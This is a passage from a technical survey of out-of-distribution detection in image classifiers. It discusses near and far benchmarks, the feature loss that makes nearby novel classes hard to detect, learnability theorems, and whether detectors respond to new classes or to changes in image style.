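The averages that Guglielmo and Masana report make this less surprising. The known CIFAR-100 images have an average energy score of 11.1. CIFAR-10 photographs average 7.7 and Tiny ImageNet 7.4, while the digits, house numbers, textures and scenes all fall between 7.4 and 7.8. The network's class scores are about as weak for a handwritten digit as for a photograph of a ship, so average energy separates known images from the rest but does not separate near inputs from far ones.

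The labels "near" and "far" thus don't depend on the network under test, and they may not predict which inputs are hard for a particular network and score, whether the test sets were grouped by content or by earlier detectors' results. Difficulty also depends on which dataset supplies the known classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are each in the other's near group, and Tiny ImageNet is in both groups, yet MSP scores 88.03% when CIFAR-10 is the known dataset and 80.27% when CIFAR-100 is. A near-OOD score means little unless the paper names the known classes, the test sets and the network.

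### A gradient instead of two groups

Long and colleagues use eight levels of semantic shift instead of the near and far labels, in a benchmark called IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD). They fit a straight line to each detector's scores, and its slope is the average number of AUROC points gained per level. With a ResNet-50, the slope is 5.6 for both MSP and ASH, 6.6 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 3.5 for the Mahalanobis distance. Over the seven steps between levels, a slope of 5.6 gives the rise of nearly 40 points mentioned earlier.

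The scores also lie close to a straight line, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 for these four detectors. A steady slope has no natural point where near ends and far begins, so the size of the gap depends on which levels a benchmark's designers count as near and which as far. If MSP followed its line exactly, the gap would be 22 points between the lower four levels and the upper four, and 34 points between the lowest two and the highest two.

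The slope is hard to interpret because semantic and covariate shift usually increase together in ImageNet-21K, the source of the test images. It has 472,201 images at the lowest level of both shifts, but only 898 that combine the highest semantic level with the lowest covariate level. Long and colleagues therefore used a text-to-image model to generate a second set, with 5,000 images for every combination of levels. On those images the slope falls to 2.3 for MSP and 3.5 for ASH. They attribute the drop to detectors partly distinguishing generated images from real ones, which raises the scores at the low levels. The slope remains positive for all eight detectors they tested, so its direction is more certain than its size.

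The other complication is that some images at the lowest levels are new only in name. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class called "African elephant", and ImageNet-21K has one called "African bush elephant". Such cases lower any average that includes them. MSP scores 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the part with larger semantic shifts.

### What larger pretrained models changed

In 2021 it seemed that pretraining might close much of the gap. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan pretrained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet-21K. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and tested it with CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The AUROC rose from 85%, the previous best, to more than 96%.

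The transformer design alone does not seem to explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K. Both classified known images about five points more accurately than the ResNet-50, but neither was noticeably better at detecting novel ones. ASH lost much of its advantage on transformers, perhaps because its designers developed it for older networks.

Pretraining on more data did help, though unevenly. Zhang and colleagues compared three models with the same transformer backbone:

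- an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet-1K;
- CLIP, which they gave only the class names;
- DINOv2, a model pretrained on a large image collection without labels, to which they added a simple classifier.

DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier on both near and far inputs. CLIP did much better than the classifier on far inputs but had mixed results on near ones. The researchers thought it was too early to judge CLIP, because most detectors did not work with it at the time.

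A serious objection to treating these results as evidence about novelty is that the "novel" classes may not have been new to the model. ImageNet-21K includes cats, ships and trucks, so the 2021 network had very probably trained on labelled pictures of them before it was tested on them as unknown classes. The SSB-hard classes also come from ImageNet-21K. OpenOOD's ban on shared classes covers the outliers that researchers supply to a detector but not the data used to pretrain a model.

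Long and colleagues assume that CLIP has seen all the data in their benchmark, and they count this same exposure as an advantage because it lets CLIP act as a fair "referee" of how far each image has shifted. If the assumption is right, CLIP would be a poor choice for testing how models react to things they have never seen.

How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. If a dog-breed app should reject wolves, it helps that the underlying model has already seen wolves, and a high score on such a test is informative. The same score is much less informative if the detector must flag an undescribed species or a new kind of road obstacle, since no pretraining set could have included these.

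### Results from 2025 and 2026

Without extra data, near scores on the smaller benchmarks have improved little. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) trains a ResNet-18 to rank all the classes in a consistent order, whereas ordinary training only rewards putting the right class first. An image labelled "cat" should then produce the usual runners-up for a cat, and the detector treats departures from that order as signs of novelty. On ImageNet-200 the method scores 85.30% on the near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, the best near result in the paper's comparison, and 92.14% on the far sets. MSP, a method from 2017, scores 83.34% and 90.13%.

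Progress on CIFAR-100 is smaller still. Denipitiyage and colleagues list 17 methods that use no real outliers, and the best near score among them is 81.31%, one point above MSP. It comes from GEN, which rescores the softmax probabilities. Scores have improved more on CIFAR-10, where the best near score without real outliers in OpenOOD v1.5 is 92.68%, against 88.03% for MSP. That score comes from a network that also learns to recognise rotations.

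On ImageNet-1K, new methods still tend to improve detection more on far inputs than on near ones. Guglielmo and Masana's method ranks an image's activations by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank in known images, so images differ only in how their features are ranked. With a ResNet-50, it lowers the energy score's AUROC by 0.8 points on SSB-hard, a near set, but raises it by 3.5 points on NINCO, the other near set, and by 3.1 to 4.8 points on the three far sets.

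Their main results average three far datasets and two near ones together, which makes the near performance hard to see. The highest average they report for a ResNet-50 is 91.62%, from the AdaSCALE method. If its far average were 97%, its near average would be about 84%.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests CLIP-based methods on far and near inputs, using a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16. The far test uses ImageNet-1K as the known classes and scenes, textures and living species as novel ones. The near test uses CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, with half the species in each group of related birds as known. MCM, the version of MSP for CLIP, scores 90.2% on the far test and 75.4% on the near one.

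CoOD, the method of Liu and colleagues, scores 96.2% and 95.2%. It uses a language model to list the visible parts of each class, then locates each part in the image and checks how well it matches the description and whether the parts are arranged as they are in training images. On the birds, most of the gain comes from a single part, such as the head, which is enough for an AUROC of 95.8%, although that experiment used the dataset's own part annotations. CoOD is much slower than MCM, processing 1.5 images per second against 89.

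This does not show that the near-far gap has closed, because the two tests have different known classes and CLIP's pretraining data may well have included the held-out birds. Liu and colleagues also built a test from ImageNet classes that share similar parts, such as cup and coffee mug or warplane and airliner, and treated each class in turn as the known one. On that test, MCM scores 68.8% and CoOD 75.4%.

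### A test with real species

Plankton monitoring involves both near and far inputs in practice. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) uses images from Daya Bay in southern China, where jellyfish and other plankton can clog a nuclear power station's cooling system. It treats 54 of the dataset's 92 categories as known. The near set contains 26 categories of related but rarer or less important organisms. One far set contains the remaining 12 categories, mostly bubbles, body fragments and particles. The other contains seven standard image collections, such as CIFAR-10 and a collection of house numbers.

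They tested 22 detectors on networks trained from scratch, so pretraining cannot have revealed the novel classes. Four of the detectors gave these AUROCs:

| Score | Near: related organisms (%) | Far: bubbles and particles (%) | Far: standard image collections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.41 | 93.54 | 87.58 |
| Energy | 94.73 | 87.53 | 94.05 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.40 | 96.67 | 99.98 |
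| ViM | 96.26 | 97.57 | 99.97 |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features fall outside the directions in which the training features mostly vary. ViM and the Mahalanobis distance both do worse on near inputs than on far ones, as expected. MSP shows the reverse order and does worst on the images unrelated to the sea.

The comparison across columns is not exact because Han and colleagues report each detector on whichever of nine networks suited it best, and that network could differ between the near and far tests. They also seem to have chosen the networks using the test scores, which would raise every detector's scores a little. The Mahalanobis distance used the same type of network, a DenseNet-169, in both tests, so its rise from 93.40% on near inputs to 99.98% on far ones is the clearest evidence of a gap.

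The near scores are far higher than the roughly 76% that MSP and energy reach on ImageNet-1K, but the detectors still make many errors. When ViM's threshold is set to accept 95% of the known plankton, it also accepts 23% of the near images and 14% of the bubbles and particles. It accepts only 0.01% of the standard images, which a camera in Daya Bay would never encounter.

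## Why are inputs from nearby classes hard to detect?

The scores of near inputs overlap with those of known images mainly because training teaches a classifier only to tell its own classes apart. Nothing in this training makes the network keep other information, even if that information would immediately reveal a new class.

### What a classifier discards

Suppose that every input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$. Two known classes have their centres at $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and the inputs of each class scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The second number has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. A network can classify as well as possible with the single feature $h = x_1$ and the class scores

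$$g_1 = -3h, \qquad g_2 = 3h.$$

Now a new class appears with its centre at $(3, 4)$. The network maps this centre to $h = 3$, the same value as the centre of the second known class. The logits are −9 and 9 for both centres, and the network gives the second class a probability above 99.999%. MSP, maximum logit, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance all depend on the input only through $h$, so none of them can separate the new class from the second known one. Since these scores also treat the two known classes alike, their AUROC is 50%. A detector with access to $x_2$ would have an AUROC of 99.8%.

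Moving the new class further away does not necessarily make it easier to detect. A class at $(3, 40)$ would be just as hard to detect, while one at $(0, 4)$ would land halfway between the known classes and get a top probability of 50%. Detection depends on whether the new class differs from the known ones in a feature that the network kept. A house number differs from CIFAR-10 photographs in so many ways that some of the differences are likely to affect the kept features. A wolf differs from a dog in only a few details, and the network may not have needed any of them.

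Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with photographs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. With dogs as the new class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the two main directions of the feature space, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. This makes sense because fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have them too.

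A classifier may separate the known classes by features that don't belong to the objects in the pictures. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) discusses a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, for which a background of water or land is a useful clue. A photograph of water with no bird in it belongs to neither class but contains that clue. Five existing detectors caught only 23% to 42% of such images. A method that first finds the pixels belonging to a known class, and scores only those, caught 99%.

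The two-number example is extreme because its network keeps a single feature. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features and retain much information they don't strictly need, so how much they lose has to be measured.

### How much of the error comes from lost information?

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure the wrong quantity. A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and a logit-based detector measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither quantity is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution. They stress that a dog is easy to tell from a car or a truck, but that training a classifier only on cars and trucks doesn't require it to learn the difference.

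To measure how much error comes from indistinguishable features, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K (two ResNets and two vision transformers) and three sets of novel images: Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K classes that don't overlap in meaning with the known ones. For each combination they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates the features of known images from those of novel ones, and tested it on images it had not seen. Real detectors can't train on the novel set they will face, so Li and colleagues use the oracle as a stand-in for the best possible feature-based detector and attribute its errors to indistinguishable features.

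They then computed the Mahalanobis distance twice. The first version used all the features. The second used only the main directions of variation in the known and novel features together, with the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) chosen to give the best AUROC. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the error of the ordinary version splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{all}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}.$$

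In a hypothetical example, the AUROC is 75% with all features, 87% with the selected ones and 92% with the oracle. Of the 25 points of total error, 8 would come from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant ones and 5 from other causes.

In the experiments, selecting the right directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle for the vision transformers. The features therefore still contained much of the information needed to detect the novel images, but the detector could not identify which directions held it.

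Irrelevant features can make a new class much harder to detect. Suppose one feature shifts by 4 standard deviations for a new class, and the detector uses only that feature. The squared distance then has an AUROC of about 99.5%, meaning it ranks the novel input above the known one in about 99.5% of pairs. Adding 99 independent features that have the same distribution for known and novel inputs lowers the AUROC to about 77%, because they contribute only random variation to the distance.

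The detector's designer can't drop the irrelevant features in advance, because which features are relevant depends on the novel data. Li and colleagues found that, for a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but clearly worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only the training data, but on transformers they performed little or no better than plain Mahalanobis distance.

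Larger models reduce both kinds of error, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared 12 models, up to ViT-G/14, a very large version of DINOv2. Even with ViT-G/14, indistinguishable features caused the oracle to put more than 5% of pairs in the wrong order on ImageNet-OOD. For every model, the best real detector did worse than the oracle. When the MSP threshold was set to accept 95% of known images, the largest DINOv2 model still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 77% for a ResNet-50.

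Li and colleagues call the first error "irreducible", which is a stronger claim than their test can support, because a linear classifier isn't the best possible detector for every arrangement of features. If two known classes sit at −3 and 3 on one feature and a new class sits at 0, no linear boundary separates the new class from the known ones, and a linear oracle gets 50%. Using the distance to the nearest class centre gets about 93%. The error they attribute to indistinguishable features may be too high in some cases. Their figure for irrelevant features is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the oracle.

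The same limits apply to logit-based detectors, because two inputs with the same features also have the same logits.

### Uncertainty about the label

A classifier can be unsure which known class an image belongs to even when the image clearly belongs to one. Given a photograph of a cat beside a dog, a good classifier might give each label a probability of 50%. Its MSP novelty score is then 0.5, although both animals are familiar. A classifier can also be confident about a novel input, for example by giving a wolf a 90% probability of being a dog.

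Li and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake on ImageNet-1K. Many ImageNet images contain objects from several classes, and an earlier project had people mark which labels apply to each image. The networks were much less certain about images with more than one valid label. Logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating these known-class images from the novel ones in ImageNet-OOD.

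A ResNet-50 made the opposite mistake on the "striped" category of the Textures dataset, often giving these images a high probability for some ImageNet class. The logit-based scores did about as well as guessing on them. Textures is one of the far datasets in the OpenOOD benchmark, so this failure isn't limited to near inputs. But "striped" is only one category, and the same scores do much better on Textures as a whole.

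They report a similar failure in language, with a version of the BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known sentence pairs, it also accepted about 95% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia. The SNLI figure is weak evidence of this failure because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so by the class-based definition its pairs are covariate-shifted ID inputs, which a detector should accept.

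One proposed remedy is to separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as with the cat and the dog in one photograph, and more training examples don't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to know which model is right. Instead of one set of parameters, a Bayesian method or an ensemble uses many plausible ones, $\Theta$, and splits the total uncertainty as follows, where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy and $\mathcal{I}$ is mutual information:

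$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(Y; \Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

If both models in a two-model ensemble give "cat" and "dog" 50% each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 90% to "cat" and the other gives 90% to "dog", the average is still 50% each and the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.53 bits are now epistemic because the models disagree. This split solves the problem of the photograph with two animals, because a detector that used only the epistemic part would not flag it.

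Measuring epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of the missing feature. In the two-number example, suppose a Bayesian classifier has a weight on each coordinate. After a few training examples, the weight on $x_2$ is uncertain, so plausible models make different predictions for an input from the new class at $(3, 4)$, and its epistemic uncertainty is high. After many examples, the weight is zero in all plausible models. They all assign the input to the second known class with complete confidence, so its epistemic uncertainty almost vanishes.

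Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian final layer to ResNet-18 features for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the number of training examples grew, the range of plausible parameters shrank and novelty detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary network with a single set of parameters. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the parameters, can't be the same as novelty, since collecting more images of dogs doesn't make other animals less novel. The evidence is strongest for a single linear layer, whose weights the training data can determine. In a deep network, many settings of the parameters may fit the known classes equally well and still disagree about other inputs, so some epistemic uncertainty might remain even with unlimited data.

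A generative model that estimates the density $p(x)$ of the training data doesn't depend on labels. But detection depends on the ratio of $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ to $p(x)$, and the density gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and novel ones from a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect density model, centred on 0, has an AUROC of about 86%. A model centred very far to the left fits the known data badly, yet it reaches about 92% because it gives lower density to inputs further to the right, where the novel inputs happen to lie.

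### What can be proved about learning to detect

These experiments tested particular scores, and a better algorithm might avoid their failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used learning theory to study the more general question of whether any algorithm trained only on known data can learn to detect novel data. Their paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, gave the first systematic answer.

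In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID inputs and produces a rule $h$, which gives each new input a known label or the label "novel". The rule must come from a fixed collection $H$, such as all the rules that a network of a certain size can represent. A domain is a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD. If a share $\alpha$ of test inputs is novel, the risk of a rule is

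$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where the two terms are its average losses on known and on novel inputs. OOD detection is learnable over a set of domains if a single algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R^\alpha(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R^\alpha(h)\big] \leq \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every domain in the set and every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. This is demanding. The algorithm never sees a novel input or learns how common they are, and it must approach the best rule in $H$ at the same rate for every domain.

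The first obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. Suppose that known inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 2 and novel ones over the interval from 1 to 3, so that an input between 1 and 2 could be either. The best rule accepts inputs in that range if novel inputs are rare and flags them if novel inputs are common. If $\alpha$ is the proportion of inputs that are novel, the lowest possible error is $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)/2$, which rises from 0 to 25% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and falls back to 0. The algorithm doesn't know $\alpha$, so it has to use one rule for all values of $\alpha$. The error of a fixed rule changes linearly with $\alpha$, so no single rule can achieve the lowest error at every $\alpha$, however many training examples there are.

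Fang and colleagues' main results are:

- **Overlap.** If any domain in the set has overlapping distributions, and $H$ can get the risk on known inputs and the risk on novel inputs each down to zero separately, detection isn't learnable.
- **All domains.** If the set contains every possible domain, detection isn't learnable for any $H$ that offers at least two ways of dividing inputs into known and novel.
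- **No overlap.** Over all domains without overlap, detection is still not learnable if for every input some rule in $H$ flags it, $H$ has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how flexible its rules are), and there is no limit on the number of inputs that a rule can accept.
- **Neural networks.** For fully connected networks, and for detectors that threshold a softmax or energy score, a suitable architecture makes detection learnable over all domains without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.
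- **A fixed gap.** If the two distributions always lie more than some distance $\tau$ apart, the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, and the known classes are learnable in the ordinary sense, a suitable $H$ makes detection learnable. A nearest-neighbour detector then works.

The result for neural networks is less encouraging than the finite number of fixed-size images might suggest. The CIFAR-10 format allows $256^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{7398}$. Fang and colleagues also prove that with one known class, $H$ must contain almost every possible rule over these inputs, and no practical network can represent that many.

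They equate the fixed gap with far-OOD detection. In some near-OOD tasks, known and new inputs may overlap, in which case detection may not be learnable, and they leave a theory of near-OOD detection as an open question. The overlap theorem doesn't apply when the known classes overlap with one another, because no rule then has zero risk on known inputs. They therefore conjecture that detection with several known classes is sometimes learnable even when known and new inputs overlap.

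In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) replace the risk with the AUROC and prove similar impossibility results. The AUROC doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so the unknown $\alpha$ cannot be the only source of difficulty. In the interval example, the best ranking treats smaller numbers as more familiar when novel inputs lie between 1 and 3, but larger numbers as more familiar when they lie between −1 and 1. The training data are the same in both cases, so they do not determine which ranking to use.

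The 2022 paper left open how much separation is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, answer by distinguishing two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if a number of training examples fixed in advance is enough to reach a given accuracy on every domain in the set. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm eventually reaches that accuracy on every domain, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the domain. They ignore the labels of the known classes and place no limit on the rules the algorithm may use. They also assume that the known and novel distributions have disjoint supports, which means roughly that no input could come from both.

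| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap larger than a known distance $\tau$ | Yes | If the known data fit within a known diameter |
| A Hölder-continuous density for either the known or the novel data | Yes | If the known data fit within a known diameter |
| The known data fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
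| A convex region, and the known data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable whenever some rule in a sufficiently simple $H$ makes no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. No finite sample is enough to determine which number is missing. They prove that, across all domains without overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 25% when half the inputs are novel.

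A simple algorithm works for the second row. It accepts every input within distance $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest. Since no novel input lies within $\tau$ of a known one, the algorithm never accepts a novel input, and it accepts more of the known data as training examples accumulate.

The third row is the most relevant to near inputs, because it requires no gap. A density $f$ is Hölder-continuous if it can't change too abruptly, in the sense that

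$$|f(x) - f(x')| \leq C\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^{\gamma}$$

for constants $C$ and $\gamma$, which the algorithm must know. If the known data have such a density and the novel data lie outside their support, the density must fade towards zero near the border. Few known inputs then lie close to novel ones, and flagging every region of low density costs little. Near detection is therefore possible in principle under a plausible condition, which softens the pessimism of the 2022 results.

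The theorems apply to whatever space the detector works in, so their implications depend on which features the classifier has discarded. In the two-number example, the centres of the second known class and the new class are 4 units apart as inputs but coincide as features. If a gap separated the two classes in the original inputs, a ball-drawing detector could use it there, but the classes would overlap completely in $h$. Working on raw inputs isn't practical for images, because covering a region ten times as wide as the gap takes on the order of 100 balls in two dimensions and $10^{100}$ in a hundred. Detectors therefore need compact features, and the theorems don't establish whether a classifier's features preserve the separation. The oracle experiments suggest that for ImageNet classes these features preserve most of it.

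### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting new classes, although one might expect them to be worse if classifiers discard what they don't need. They trained networks with three methods on the standard open-set benchmarks and measured a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on its known classes and its AUROC for unknown ones. That figure pools several datasets, so part of it may arise because easy datasets, such as handwritten digits, are easy in both respects.

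Their ImageNet experiments avoid this problem. They tested networks trained on ImageNet-1K on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes each from ImageNet-21K, an "easy" set far in meaning from the known classes and a "hard" set close to them. Across many network designs the correlation was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard one, and within the ResNet family it was 1.00 and 0.99. They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing, scored inputs by the maximum logit, and beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

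Vaze and colleagues explain the link by arguing that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. But calibration describes only predictions on the known classes. The classifier in the two-number example is perfectly calibrated on its two classes, yet its confidence on the new class is above 99.999%.

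A more likely explanation is that accuracy on many varied classes requires richer features. If the example gains a third known class at $(-3, 4)$, the network needs $x_2$ to separate that class from the first, so the new class at $(3, 4)$ no longer coincides with the second. The Mahalanobis distance can now flag the new class, which lies 4 standard deviations from the nearest centre. But the best possible linear class scores (logits) at $(3, 4)$ are −13.5, 4.5 and −5.5, so the classifier still assigns the new input to the second class with more than 99.99% confidence, and the maximum logit is the same as at that class's centre. Detection here therefore requires both richer features and a score that uses them.

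On this reading, the correlation fits Li and colleagues' argument more than it refutes it. It shows that ordinary progress in image classification recovers some of the lost information, but not that accuracy is enough to detect nearby classes. The classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks was about as accurate as the OpenOOD benchmark's ResNet-18 for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, but it detected dogs hardly better than chance, because accuracy on three very different classes requires few features.

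Li and colleagues' survey of 54 models also supports a limited link between accuracy and detection. Among models with low to medium accuracy on ImageNet, the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above roughly 75% accuracy, the results scattered and the pretraining data mattered more. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROCs at almost the same accuracy, because ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K. Similarly, Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer did better than its accuracy predicted, and its pretraining data also included categories from the unknown sets.

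Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 study, later reported that detection performance correlates positively with classification accuracy on small datasets but negatively on large ones. If this held for new classes generally, better classifiers would not help on large datasets, which matter most in practice. However, the main text gives no correlation coefficient, and the tables for large datasets list AUROCs without the accuracies needed to check the claim.

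The claim also doesn't separate new classes from changed conditions, and their large-scale tests include both. An inverse relation would be unsurprising for changed conditions, since a classifier that handles blurred photographs well is likely to be less uncertain about them. Even their small-scale results are mixed. When they replaced ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with ARPL+CS, accuracy on the known classes fell from 95.5% to 91.0%, while detection with the maximum-logit score on the OOD tests improved slightly. For new classes on ImageNet, the near-perfect correlation within the ResNet family remains better documented than the inverse one.

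## Do detectors respond to new classes or to changed conditions?

Most far-OOD test sets, like the house numbers, differ from the training data in source and style as well as in class, so a detector that flags them may be responding to the new classes or to the change in source and style.

Imagine two detectors for the CIFAR-10 classifier. One responds only to the class of an image and never makes a mistake about it. The other responds only to style, and is just as reliable. Their AUROCs on three tests would be:

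| Familiar images | Novel images | Class-only detector (%) | Style-only detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs of dogs | House numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary photographs of dogs | Ordinary photographs of wolves | 100 | 50 |
| Drawings of dogs | Ordinary photographs of wolves | 100 | 0 |

The usual far-OOD test is the one with house numbers, and it can't tell the two detectors apart.

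Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built something close to the style-only detector. They trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and scored each test image only by the mean and standard deviation of the activations in each channel of the network's first layer. These statistics reflect contrast and texture, and contain little information about what an image depicts. The score had an AUROC of 99.96% on far sets of textures, objects and scenes, and 99.78% on two near sets, one of letters and one of clothing. MSP scored 98.77% on the far sets and 96.06% on the near sets. A detector can therefore almost solve this benchmark without recognising digits. MNIST is an extreme case, though, because its digits vary far less in style than ordinary photographs do.

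### Test images that differ only in class

Yang and colleagues built the *ImageNet-OOD* test set to measure how detectors respond to new classes with as little change of style as possible. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes, which they chose by hand to avoid overlap with the known classes. All the images come from ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of ImageNet-1K, so known and new images went through the same collection process.

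They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K and averaged the AUROCs over the networks. The table shows seven of the nine detectors. OpenImage-O comes from a different photograph collection. In the last column, the familiar images are artistic renditions of known classes from ImageNet-R instead of ordinary photographs.

| Score | OpenImage-O against ImageNet-1K (%) | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-1K (%) | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R (%) |
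|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

On OpenImage-O, maximum logit, ViM and ASH beat MSP by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points, respectively. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points, ViM matches it, and ASH is 0.3 points behind. None of the nine detectors beats MSP by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD.

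Yang and colleagues then examined the images where ViM or ASH disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag texture-like images, and ASH tended to flag images containing text. Such images were more common in OpenImage-O, but the comparison covers only a dozen images per dataset, so it is only suggestive.

The gains may also vanish because the new classes in ImageNet-OOD are closer in meaning to the known ones. Most are siblings of known classes in ImageNet's hierarchy, as food processor is of microwave. Since the images are also closer in style, the drop from OpenImage-O to ImageNet-OOD could come from either difference. Three further experiments address the response to style more directly.

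The first compares the two kinds of shift at the same visual distance. Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, so that the images in a subset lay about equally far from their closest ImageNet-1K image. They scored each subset with a ResNet-50, computed its AUROC against ordinary ImageNet-1K images, and fitted a line to each dataset:

$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{distance}.$$

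Here, a high AUROC on ImageNet-R means that the detector reacts strongly to a change of style. For the energy score, the 95% interval for $\alpha$ was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD, so at a similar distance, a painting of a known animal tended to raise the score more than a photograph of an unknown object did. The intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct but overlapped for MSP. However, $\alpha$ is the height of the line at distance zero, so the difference in $\alpha$ matches the gap at other distances only if the two lines have similar slopes.

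The second experiment is a demonstration with a single photograph of an ostrich, which a ResNet-50 recognised with almost 100% confidence. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After a zoom, the network still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP rated it as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. That figure fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct.

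MSP may have changed least because, unlike the energy score, it does not depend on the overall level of the logits. If a zoom lowers every logit by about the same amount, MSP hardly changes, but the energy score moves towards "novel".

The third experiment used five ResNet-50s with random parameters. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so a detector that responds only to classes should have an AUROC of about 50% on any images. Seven detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they scored heavily blurred ImageNet photographs as novel, and noisy photographs and ImageNet-R images as familiar. These detectors are therefore somewhat sensitive to image statistics even before the network is trained. Training can change the direction of this sensitivity, since detectors score ImageNet-R images as novel when they use trained networks.

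### When changed conditions must count as familiar

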